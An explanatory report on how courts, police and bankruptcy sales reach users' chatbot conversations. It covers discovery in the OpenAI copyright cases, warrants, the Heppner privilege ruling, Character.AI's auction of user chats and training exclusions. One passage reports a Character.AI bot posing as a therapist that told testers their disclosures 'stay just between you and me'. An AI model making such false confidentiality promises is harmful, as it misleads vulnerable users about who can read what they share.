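In her November order, Wang cited *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright in song lyrics. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen had ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records of Claude's use, and Wang faulted OpenAI for not explaining why that order was not instructive. OpenAI said it had no chance to explain because the plaintiffs suing OpenAI first relied on the case in a brief filed at the same time as its own.

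The dispute in California was about statistics. In March 2025 van Keulen had ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of prompts and answers, as Music Business Worldwide reported. The two sides then had to work out how large that was. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) sets out their positions. The music publishers wanted 24.5 million records and Anthropic offered 1 million. Both assumed that about 0.006% of records would be relevant, and both wanted 95% confidence in the result. They disagreed about the relative margin of error, meaning how far the estimate could be from the true rate, as a percentage of that rate. The size of the sample is roughly

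n = z²(1 − p) / (p × r²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected rate and r is the margin of error. Because r is squared, halving the margin quadruples the sample. Anthropic's margin of 25% gives about 1 million records, and the publishers' 5% gives about 25 million. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), van Keulen settled on about 11.3%, which gives 5 million. The same formula helps explain why the news publishers wanted more than 20 million ChatGPT conversations. At their lowest estimated rate, 0.001%, a sample of 20 million has a margin of about 14%, while 120 million would bring it down to about 6%.

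OpenAI argued that *Concord* was no precedent because Anthropic had volunteered to hand over its sample without filtering it for relevance. Van Keulen therefore never had to decide whether a court could force a company to do so despite its users' privacy interests. Anthropic was also producing single prompts with their answers, while OpenAI had to produce whole conversations, which usually reveal more about a person.

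OpenAI was right about this. In her May order, van Keulen considered privacy when deciding how confidential the Claude records should be, not when setting the sample size. She repeated from an earlier order that users had a privacy interest at stake, and she let Anthropic mark all the records "Confidential". She did not require Anthropic to redact them, which she thought would be "impractical if not impossible" to do pair by pair. But this did not help OpenAI much. When Wang refused to reconsider in December, she gave her own reasons for finding the 20 million conversations relevant and the burden small.

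The case may matter more as a warning to other developers. Anthropic's decision not to ask for a relevance filter made sense in a dispute about sample size, but it meant that nobody argued for one on behalf of Claude's users. Within six months, a judge on the other side of the country cited the result against ChatGPT's users.

### What de-identification can and cannot hide

De-identification makes it harder to tell who wrote a conversation, but it leaves most of the contents readable. OpenAI's standard process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. In two sworn statements, OpenAI's witnesses said the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, personal finances, source code or a trading strategy. A lawyer reading the sample could therefore learn about a person's illness or debts without learning their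 name.

Sometimes the reader could also work out the user's name. Long conversations are riskier than short ones because small details add up. If a user mentions a rare illness, a job at a village school and the date of a custody hearing, those details together could identify them to anyone who knows the village. OpenAI cited a case from 2006, when AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified a woman from her searches.

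The risk is probably lower here for two reasons. AOL posted its data online for anyone to study, whereas the protective order confines the ChatGPT sample to the publishers' lawyers and experts. Ryan Kriger, a former FTC privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that he could not imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. The sample is also small relative to the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI holds, so most people's chats will appear rarely if at all, and a reader will have less to piece together than the reporters had.

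But in early December Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to a second group of plaintiffs, who are suing over books. Each extra copy is one more that someone could steal or mishandle, and the protective order would be of little use after a theft. Users' protection would then depend on how thoroughly OpenAI had removed the identifying details.

### Nineteen billion redactions

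In a footnote to its letter of 14 November, OpenAI had warned Wang that it would remove more than usual if it had to produce everything. It said it had designed its de-identification process on the assumption that the publishers would receive only a relevant subset, and that it would need about two more weeks to "augment" the process.

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. According to the News Plaintiffs, it had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang asked how that many were possible in what she took to be 15.4 million logs, an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. She called the result "mind boggling" and said OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI had described its redactions as "intentionally robust".

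OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version of the conversations on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that this version still hides many of their names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for their articles. They now cite the redactions as one ground for sanctions.

OpenAI's warning in November suggests that it did not improvise the redactions to frustrate the publishers. But its wish to protect users does not easily explain why it hid the names of newspapers, which are not private. Part of the explanation may be technical. News articles contain many names, places and dates, so a tool that removes such details from a conversation will also remove them from any article text that ChatGPT has copied into it. The more of these details OpenAI removed to protect users, the less the publishers could learn about copying. OpenAI's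 earlier proposal would have avoided much of this conflict, because the company could have searched the conversations for matching text before redacting them and then produced only the matches.

### The further set ordered in March 2026

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, so they may contain more copying than later ones. Wang said she would explain her reasons in a later opinion. In *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) describe the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered". They add that the two sides were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential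 settlement conference that Friday.

The publishers' sanctions motion of July 2026 mostly refers to 78 million conversations that OpenAI had collected for its internal project Giraffe, but it also mentions a second set of 10 million. Together they make 88 million, so the order very probably covered both, although neither Bloomberg Law nor the publishers explain the figure this way.

Including the 20 million from the first sample, the publishers could receive up to 108 million conversations, depending on how many appear in both samples. That maximum is close to the 120 million they requested in July 2025. Nine weeks before the March order, Stein had counted the reduction to 20 million among the safeguards for users.

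Even with the new conversations, the publishers still depend mainly on the original sample of 20 million for evidence of ChatGPT looking up articles online to answer questions. They say neither of the older sets includes such chats.

OpenAI had opposed handing over the 78 million conversations partly on privacy grounds. In May 2026 it told the publishers that the set had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer it had provided for inspecting its training data. The publishers replied in their motion that this "makes no sense". If OpenAI was right, it had already given the publishers' lawyers access to all 78 million conversations before the dispute over the 20 million began.

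## Warrants and subpoenas for one user's conversations

Police, prosecutors and private litigants usually want one person's chats and that person's identity, whereas the news publishers wanted a large sample of conversations without users' names. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to give user records to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency, so complying with a lawful demand does not break the promise. A user's protection therefore depends on what the law requires of whoever makes the demand, and on whether the user learns of the demand in time to challenge it.

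### What each kind of demand can reach

The Stored Communications Act gives US investigators three main ways to get records from a provider.

| Instrument | Who approves it | What it usually obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, usually without a judge | Basic account details, such as a name, email address and payment information |
| Court order under the Act | A judge, if specific facts suggest that the records matter to an investigation | Further records about the account, but not the conversations |
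| Search warrant | A judge who finds probable cause | The conversations |

As written, the Act would let investigators obtain some stored messages with less than a warrant. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and technology companies have generally insisted on one since. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, the company discloses conversations to US law enforcement only "in response to a valid warrant or equivalent". Anthropic promises to require "valid legal process" and gives a subpoena and a warrant as examples, but doesn't say which kind of data needs which.

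Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that it does. She notes that for over 20 years courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. On her reading, the Act protects both the user's prompts and the model's answers. Federal investigators seem to agree, since they have used warrants to get prompts from OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok.

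The Constitution may protect chats even if the Act does not. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that people keep their privacy rights in phone location data that they let Google store. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that they do not lose those rights "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That seems to conflict with Stein's remark five months earlier that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. A chat about an illness is at least as revealing as a record of someone's movements, so Kagan's reasoning should apply to it too. But the case was about location data, and the justices left the lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was valid, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*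 (2026). Pfefferkorn had warned before the decision that lower courts tend to read such rulings narrowly.

Investigators can also block a deletion without a judge's approval. The Act lets them require a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or other legal process. Someone who deletes a chat the day after such a request may believe it will be gone in 30 days, but OpenAI could keep a copy for six months. OpenAI says only that it "may" tell the user about the request.

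Private litigants cannot get a warrant. They can subpoena the provider, but Colorado Lawyer expects the Act to keep them from getting the conversations that way. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas only if they come from or through a California court. It may also object if the litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the opposing party. That party has a weaker defence against such a request, because the Act restricts providers, not users.

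Such chats can be very personal. A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms harmed his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one chat, he asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The Washington Post found 12 cases, including this one, in which chatbot conversations appeared in public court records over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

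### When the user finds out

Police who serve a warrant on a provider do not have to tell the user, so the user's only warning may be the notice that the company has voluntarily promised. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data to a government "unless prohibited by law". Anthropic promises similar notice unless it believes the law forbids it. Both companies also make exceptions for emergencies, and Anthropic makes another where a child is at risk. When a government wants a business customer's data, Anthropic generally asks the government to approach the customer first.

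Gag orders are the usual legal bar to telling users that the government has demanded their data. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can forbid a provider from telling the user if notice would probably endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The FBI can also impose secrecy, without asking a judge first, when it sends a national security letter, which demands limited information about a user's identity. A gag order overrides a company's commitment to notify users, since the company would otherwise have told the user. OpenAI promises to give notice once the order expires, but by then the government already has the data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to challenge gag orders on its users' behalf.

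Early notice can let users challenge a demand for their data before the company answers it. In June 2026, lawyers for a defendant named Kim learned of a government demand to OpenAI in time to ask a federal court in New York to block it. They argued that the demand was too broad and would reveal his communications with them. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, Inner City Press (2026) reported. Subpoenas that agencies issue without a judge sometimes fail once someone objects. The digital rights group EFF found that US immigration authorities had withdrawn some of their demands for data about internet users after the users went to court or the companies objected.

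### The Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI

In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data, shortly after court records in Maine became public. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites for child sexual abuse material. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had described some of his prompts and the answers. The prompts and answers apparently had nothing to do with the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

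The agent put these exchanges in a sworn statement, and a judge issued a warrant for the matching account. The warrant covered the person's other conversations, name, address and any payment data. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

OpenAI's rule that investigators need a warrant to obtain conversations worked as intended in this case. Pfefferkorn examined the case in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) and thought the warrant was properly narrow. Investigators had good reason to suspect this particular user, and a long, distinctive answer was unlikely to appear in anyone else's account.

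She worried about later warrants. If OpenAI can find the one account that received a particular answer, it can probably also list every account that entered a particular question. Police already use such warrants to ask Google who searched for an address or whose phone was near a crime. After Google began complying with the location warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. A warrant for everyone who had asked ChatGPT about abortion pills, for example, would cover many people who were not suspected of anything.

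OpenAI's policy offers some protection against broad demands, because a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The rule is less strict than it sounds, since the Maine warrant met it without a name or an email address. OpenAI could still refuse a demand that matched thousands of people, but it has not said it would. It is also unclear whether the company can search further back than the 30 days it described in the copyright case.

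### Chats with Claude in *United States v. Heppner*

Investigators can often get a user's conversations without asking the developer. When FBI agents searched Bradley Heppner's home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Prosecutors had charged Heppner, a business executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Claude to set out possible defences. He later shared the results with his lawyers, who argued that the documents were privileged.

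In *United States v. Heppner*, District Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice (Rakoff, 2026). Claude is not a lawyer, and that was enough to decide the point. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of getting legal advice, but Heppner's lawyers had not told their client to use it. If they had, Rakoff suggested, Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's assistant.

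Rakoff also held that the conversations were not confidential, relying on Anthropic's own privacy policy. Anthropic had told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose personal data to third parties "in connection with claims, disputes[,] or litigation", even without a subpoena. The exceptions in the policy counted against the user even though nobody had demanded anything from Anthropic. Rakoff also cited Stein's comment that users had voluntarily disclosed their chats.

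This part of the ruling goes too far if it means that storing something with a company destroys confidentiality. Courts do not normally treat emailing a lawyer through Gmail as giving up the privilege, although Google also has to comply with warrants. Rakoff's stronger point was that Anthropic had reserved the right to disclose data without being compelled to. A promise with a narrower exception would have given Heppner a better argument on confidentiality, though he would still have lost because Claude is not a lawyer.

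Heppner's lawyers also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this too, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. In June 2026, however, Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York state judge, blocked a civil subpoena to OpenAI because she considered the user's chats protected legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot to prepare for a lawsuit therefore cannot be sure whether the other side will get to read the chats.

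### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California, and Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs became evidence. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep the logs secret. On 3 December District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, and ordered the release of most of them on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that the judge held back chats about making explosives and other weapons.

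In the copyright case, Wang had reassured users that their chats would stay out of public view. Corley, considering whether to seal the logs in these lawsuits, started from the public's general right to see court records, which OpenAI could overcome only with specific and compelling reasons. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and the press had already published much of the material. Corley also noted that ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a struggling minor were a central issue in the lawsuits, so OpenAI had its own reasons to want the logs sealed.

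OpenAI also invoked the Stored Communications Act, an argument that may matter more to ordinary users. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal records in a case against OpenAI itself, and she did not hold that the Act could never apply. If other judges rule that the Act does not cover ChatGPT, private litigants will be able to get chats from OpenAI much more easily. The need for a warrant in criminal cases would then depend on the Constitution and OpenAI's own policy.

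The lawsuits also put pressure on OpenAI to report users' conversations to the police. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she opened another. Altman later apologised for the failure to alert them. In a Florida case, OpenAI did tell the FBI about a user, Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August 2026. OpenAI allows itself to make such reports when its reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the Zhou report was its own choice and not an override. But a court that made OpenAI pay damages for not reporting Van Rootselaar would be penalising it for keeping a conversation private.

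### How many demands the companies receive

Both companies publish counts of government requests. The table gives the number received and, in brackets, the number that led to disclosure.

| Company and period | Conversations | Account details only | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
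| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 83% of demands for conversations and 65% of demands for account details. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only the number of requests, which totaled 794, about 11 times the figure for the second half of 2024. Anthropic reported receiving no requests for the first half of 2025, and the newest report listed on its transparency page in July 2026 covered the second half of 2025.

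In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave governments conversations from 84 accounts, a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users. In the same six months, Wang ordered the company to give the news publishers 20 million de-identified conversations.

The share of demands that ended without disclosure is weak evidence that a company resists them, because the reports do not separate requests it rejected as too broad from requests for which it had no matching data. The tables also leave out civil subpoenas and chats that police find on a suspect's phone. OpenAI has not published how often it reports users to the police on its own initiative. It gives the number of national security demands only as a range, from 0 to 249 in the second half of 2025, because the government does not allow exact figures.

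### Altman's proposal for an "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting Wang's order to stop deleting chats, Altman proposed a form of privilege, which courts would have to respect, unlike OpenAI's promises. In posts quoted by VentureBeat (2025), he wrote that "something like 'AI privilege'" was needed and that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor".

In the posts, Altman did not say which chatbots or conversations the privilege would cover, or whether the user or the company could invoke it. A client can waive attorney-client privilege, and the lawyer cannot use it against the client. But if OpenAI could invoke an AI privilege for itself, it could withhold evidence about its own product from people suing it, including the families in Tumbler Ridge.

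The comparison with lawyers and doctors is also loose. Attorney-client privilege covers only requests for legal advice, and excludes requests for help committing a crime. Federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapists but no general privilege for doctors, although many states have one. Patients who sue over their mental health usually lose some of this protection, so R.K.C. might have had to hand over his chats even under Altman's rule. A privilege for everything people type into ChatGPT would be much broader than any of these. It could have kept the Maine investigators from using the administrator's chats, and the police in Florida from using Zhou's.

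The law professor Ira Robbins objects to the idea itself, arguing in a passage that Rakoff quoted in *Heppner* that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. No chatbot is in that position. OpenAI's staff may also review conversations that its software flags as dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of professional secrecy.

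The best argument for Altman's proposal is that people already confide in chatbots as they would in a professional. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm that represented R.K.C., said a 15-year-old may type things he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realising that his words could end up in a defence expert's report. A narrower privilege could address much of this concern. It might cover only conversations seeking legal or medical help, belong to the user alone, and make an exception for serious threats.

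Even a broad privilege might not have let OpenAI resume the deletions at issue in Altman's posts. Privileges limit what a party has to disclose, but litigants normally have to preserve privileged documents too, so that a judge can rule on any dispute about them. Wang would have had less reason to order OpenAI to keep the chats if nobody could use them as evidence, but the privilege alone would not have required OpenAI to delete them.

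## The sale of Character.AI's user data in bankruptcy

A bankrupt company may sell its users' conversations to pay its debts. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 while holding the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. Its users talk to AI characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors, and the chats include discussions of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

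A company that is selling everything has less reason to keep its privacy promises than one that expects to stay in business and wants to keep its customers. Its managers also owe duties to its creditors, who are paid from the sale of its assets. Customer data can be the most valuable asset left, and privacy safeguards tend to lower its price. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, an adviser to the court suggested that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before taking over some of their data. Barnes & Noble objected that such conditions "would destroy the value of the transaction" because customers would not reply, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review.

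### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code governs these sales. Its rule on personal data dates from 2005 and draws heavily on the case of Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000. Toysmart had collected names, addresses and children's birthdays under a privacy policy promising that it would "never" sell them, and then tried to sell them to the highest bidder. The FTC sued it for deception. The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the data only to a buyer that was in the same line of business, would use the data for the same purposes and would follow a suitable privacy policy. Customers had expected that no other company would get their data, but the settlement only limited which companies could.

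Congress then wrote a procedure for such cases:

1. The court looks at the privacy policy in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. If the policy does not prohibit passing personal data to outsiders, the special rule does not apply.
2. If the policy does prohibit it, the company may still go ahead with a sale that is consistent with the policy's terms.
3. If the sale would break the policy, the court needs advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman. The judge may then approve the sale after considering the circumstances, unless someone has shown that it would violate another law.

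Even an absolute promise never to sell user data therefore does not block a sale, but only requires the company to take an extra step first.

The ombudsman is an independent privacy expert, usually a lawyer, who tells the judge what customers stand to gain or lose and suggests safeguards, which the judge does not have to adopt. The bankrupt company's estate pays the bill, so creditors have a reason to oppose the appointment. In cases up to mid-2020, the median ombudsman worked about 30 hours and charged just under $14,000. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* criticises many of the reports as boilerplate. The ombudsman for General Motors, for example, reused parts of a report on Chrysler from about a month earlier. A judge can also appoint an ombudsman when the rule does not require one, as happened with the cryptocurrency lender Celsius.

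### How 23andMe sold its customers' genetic data

The DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 and had about 13 million customers at the sale hearing. It had warned customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that a sale of the business could include their data. Some older versions also promised not to sell an individual's information without explicit consent.

In *23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that only the formal policy in force on the filing date counts under section 363, not earlier versions or reassuring statements elsewhere on the website. A company could exploit this by loosening its policy just before it files. The judge acknowledged the danger but thought it limited, because even a company with a permissive policy still has to obey state law, which 23andMe had argued it did not have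 to do.

Several states require genetic-testing companies to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring their data. 23andMe planned to move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. The judge ruled that the subsidiary was not an outsider under those laws, and that the laws did not restrict who could own the subsidiary. More than 30 states initially objected to the sale, and five still opposed it at the end.

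The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, had recommended asking every customer for consent. The judge decided against it, predicting that the parties would switch to a full reorganisation, which needed no consent. The switch would have cost the estate perhaps $20 million, and customers would have lost the extra privacy promises the buyer had made. The main creditors were customers whose data hackers had accessed in 2023, so a higher price for everyone's data would help compensate them.

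The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit run by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which bid $305 million. It agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, to let customers delete their data permanently and to share nothing with insurers. 23andMe's customers got more protection than a sale without conditions would have given them, but much of it depended on the buyer's willingness to offer it.

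### What Character.AI had promised, and what the states objected to

*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the states quoted Character.AI's privacy policy against the company: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company replied that its policy already permitted the transfer. That line and the company's reply can both be true if the policy bans selling data on its own but lets it move with the business, as 23andMe's older policies did. An auction would still have surprised a user who read only the line about not selling.

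Under pressure from its debts, Character.AI asked the court for permission to sell the chats. Nobody ordered it to sell them, so bankruptcy overrides a promise less directly than Judge Wang's preservation order did. If the company's reading of the policy is right, the sale falls under an exception and breaks no promise.

Users could also have received a stronger assurance from the chatbots themselves. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that when consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist, its replies included a claim that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". Under the Missouri court's reasoning, that claim would not count under section 363 because it is not part of the formal policy, although a regulator might call it deceptive.

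The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states had also set out nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that Character.AI's template contract for bidders included none of them.

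On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. The company tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Shannon approved the bidder on condition that the company name the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

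By then the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale. They argued that state law bars Character.AI from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that people wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. They also argued that the platform cannot be transferred without the safeguards in state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

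These arguments look stronger than the one about the privacy policy. Shannon cannot approve a sale that breaks the policy once someone shows that it is also illegal. Even if the sale fits the policy, Character.AI would have to obey state law under the Missouri court's reasoning, though that decision does not bind a court in Delaware. The 23andMe case makes the states' case harder, because the company faced laws written specifically for genetic data and still found a structure that satisfied the judge. Much will depend on the exact wording of the state laws.

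### The winning bid and the under-18 accounts

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million.

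The court had not approved either deal by 5 December. Shannon was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, is entitled to buy the platform.

Character.AI denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the data was moving with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This benefits users who want to keep using the platform, but it does not limit what else the new owner can do with their chats.

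The company also said the buyer would not receive any accounts of under-18s or their associated data. The states had counted more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors in the planned sale and had asked the court to exclude at least the children's conversations. The cash price still more than doubled from the opening bid, so excluding a tenth of the accounts did not deter buyers.

The exclusion may protect fewer children than it seems to. A 14-year-old who gave a false age when signing up may have an account that looks like an adult's. The announcement also does not exclude the old chats of someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 and is now 19, although the states wanted such chats kept out. The company did not say whether it would delete the data it leaves out of the sale.

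### What the new owner may do with the chats

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, before the auction, contains assurances from Character.AI about user consent and age checks. These assurances lapse when the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*), and the buyer makes no privacy or safety commitments for after that. The table compares this contract with what 23andMe's buyer agreed to.

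| Issue | 23andMe's buyer | Character.AI's buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing privacy policy | Agreed to adopt it | No commitment |
| Deletion requests | Agreed to honour them permanently | No commitment |
| Selling the data on | Accepted limits on later mergers and sales | No limit |
| State privacy laws | Agreed to comply even where exempt as a non-profit | Must comply where they apply |

In the December announcement, Character.AI said that Smirks and Pangs was "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards. This new voluntary commitment is, on its own, no more binding than the old one. Character.AI mentioned no new restriction on the use of adults' chats in the announcement.

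The signed contract also requires a court order that allows the data to be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protects the buyer from liability for users' past interactions with the chatbots. The order must not impose duties that the buyer has not accepted. Shannon could still insist on privacy conditions, which would bind the buyer more firmly than a press statement, but Smirks and Pangs could then probably withdraw from the deal.

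State law may require the buyer to honour deletion requests even though, as the attorneys general point out, the contract does not. By March 2025, 19 states had broad privacy laws giving residents rights over their data, and these laws can apply to the buyer. A judge cannot ensure that data stays safe after a sale closes, as the Missouri court admitted in the 23andMe case, so that task falls to regulators and to people who sue.

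The signed contract does not stop the buyer from changing the privacy policy. The buyer can set different terms for new chats, within the limits of the law. Loosening the rules for old chats is riskier because FTC staff have warned about quiet, retroactive changes. Smirks and Pangs could argue that it never made the original promise, but it is unclear whether that would work.

The contract does not forbid training on the chats either, and the sale includes the AI models as well. Kentucky has accused Character Technologies of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. If that is true and the data included children's chats, withholding the children's accounts from the sale would not remove what the model had learned from those chats. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether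 the company had the right to use the data.

Users who do not trust the new owner can ask Character.AI to delete their accounts before the sale closes. About 1.9 million 23andMe customers deleted theirs during that company's bankruptcy. But Character.AI faces lawsuits and state investigations, so, like OpenAI, it may have to keep some of the deleted chats as evidence.

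## Promises about who may train on user data

OpenAI's legal hold and Character.AI's bankruptcy both leave open who may train a model on the chats. Many developers promise not to train new models on certain conversations. This training exclusion limits how a company uses a chat but not how long it keeps it, so a developer can store a conversation for years without breaking the promise.

### How a training exclusion works

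OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, including data from ChatGPT Enterprise. It may train on chats from personal plans unless users opt out in their settings. Because many people never change a default, the business policy probably protects a much larger share of its users.

Both versions have gaps. Developers still review chats that their software flags as dangerous, and Anthropic allows itself to use flagged chats to improve its safety systems. A user who rates one of ChatGPT's answers may be giving OpenAI the whole conversation to train on, even with the training setting off. Switching it off also doesn't undo past training, because training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model and nobody can readily pick out the changes that one chat made.

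A promise not to train on users' chats does not guarantee that the chats will stay confidential. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Even if that is true, OpenAI may have respected every user's training setting, since people can review chats that are never used for training.

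While Wang's preservation order was in force, OpenAI told customers that the order did not change the training default for businesses or the training setting for consumers. It said it could use the stored chats only to meet legal obligations, so the order overrode its promise to delete chats but not its limits on training. The publishers wanted evidence and had no reason to want OpenAI to train on more text. Users still had to take OpenAI's word that it kept the stored chats out of training.

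### What a US court ordered Google to share

Google's search data is the strongest example of the law forcing a company to let rivals learn from its users' behaviour. Google defended its control over who else could use the data by arguing that losing it would harm users' privacy. It was not defending a policy of keeping user data out of training, since it already used people's searches to improve its own search engine.

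In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through exclusive deals with companies such as Apple. The deals brought Google far more searches than any rival received. Google used those searches to improve its results, which attracted still more users. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of the data behind this advantage.

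Some of the data Google must release describes websites rather than people. According to FindLaw, it covers which web pages Google has crawled, when Google added or updated them, and their spam scores, and Google must release it once. The rest shows how people interact with search results, such as what they click on, and Google must release it a limited number of times with privacy safeguards. Advertising data is excluded, and the remedies last six years, as Fortune (2025) reported.

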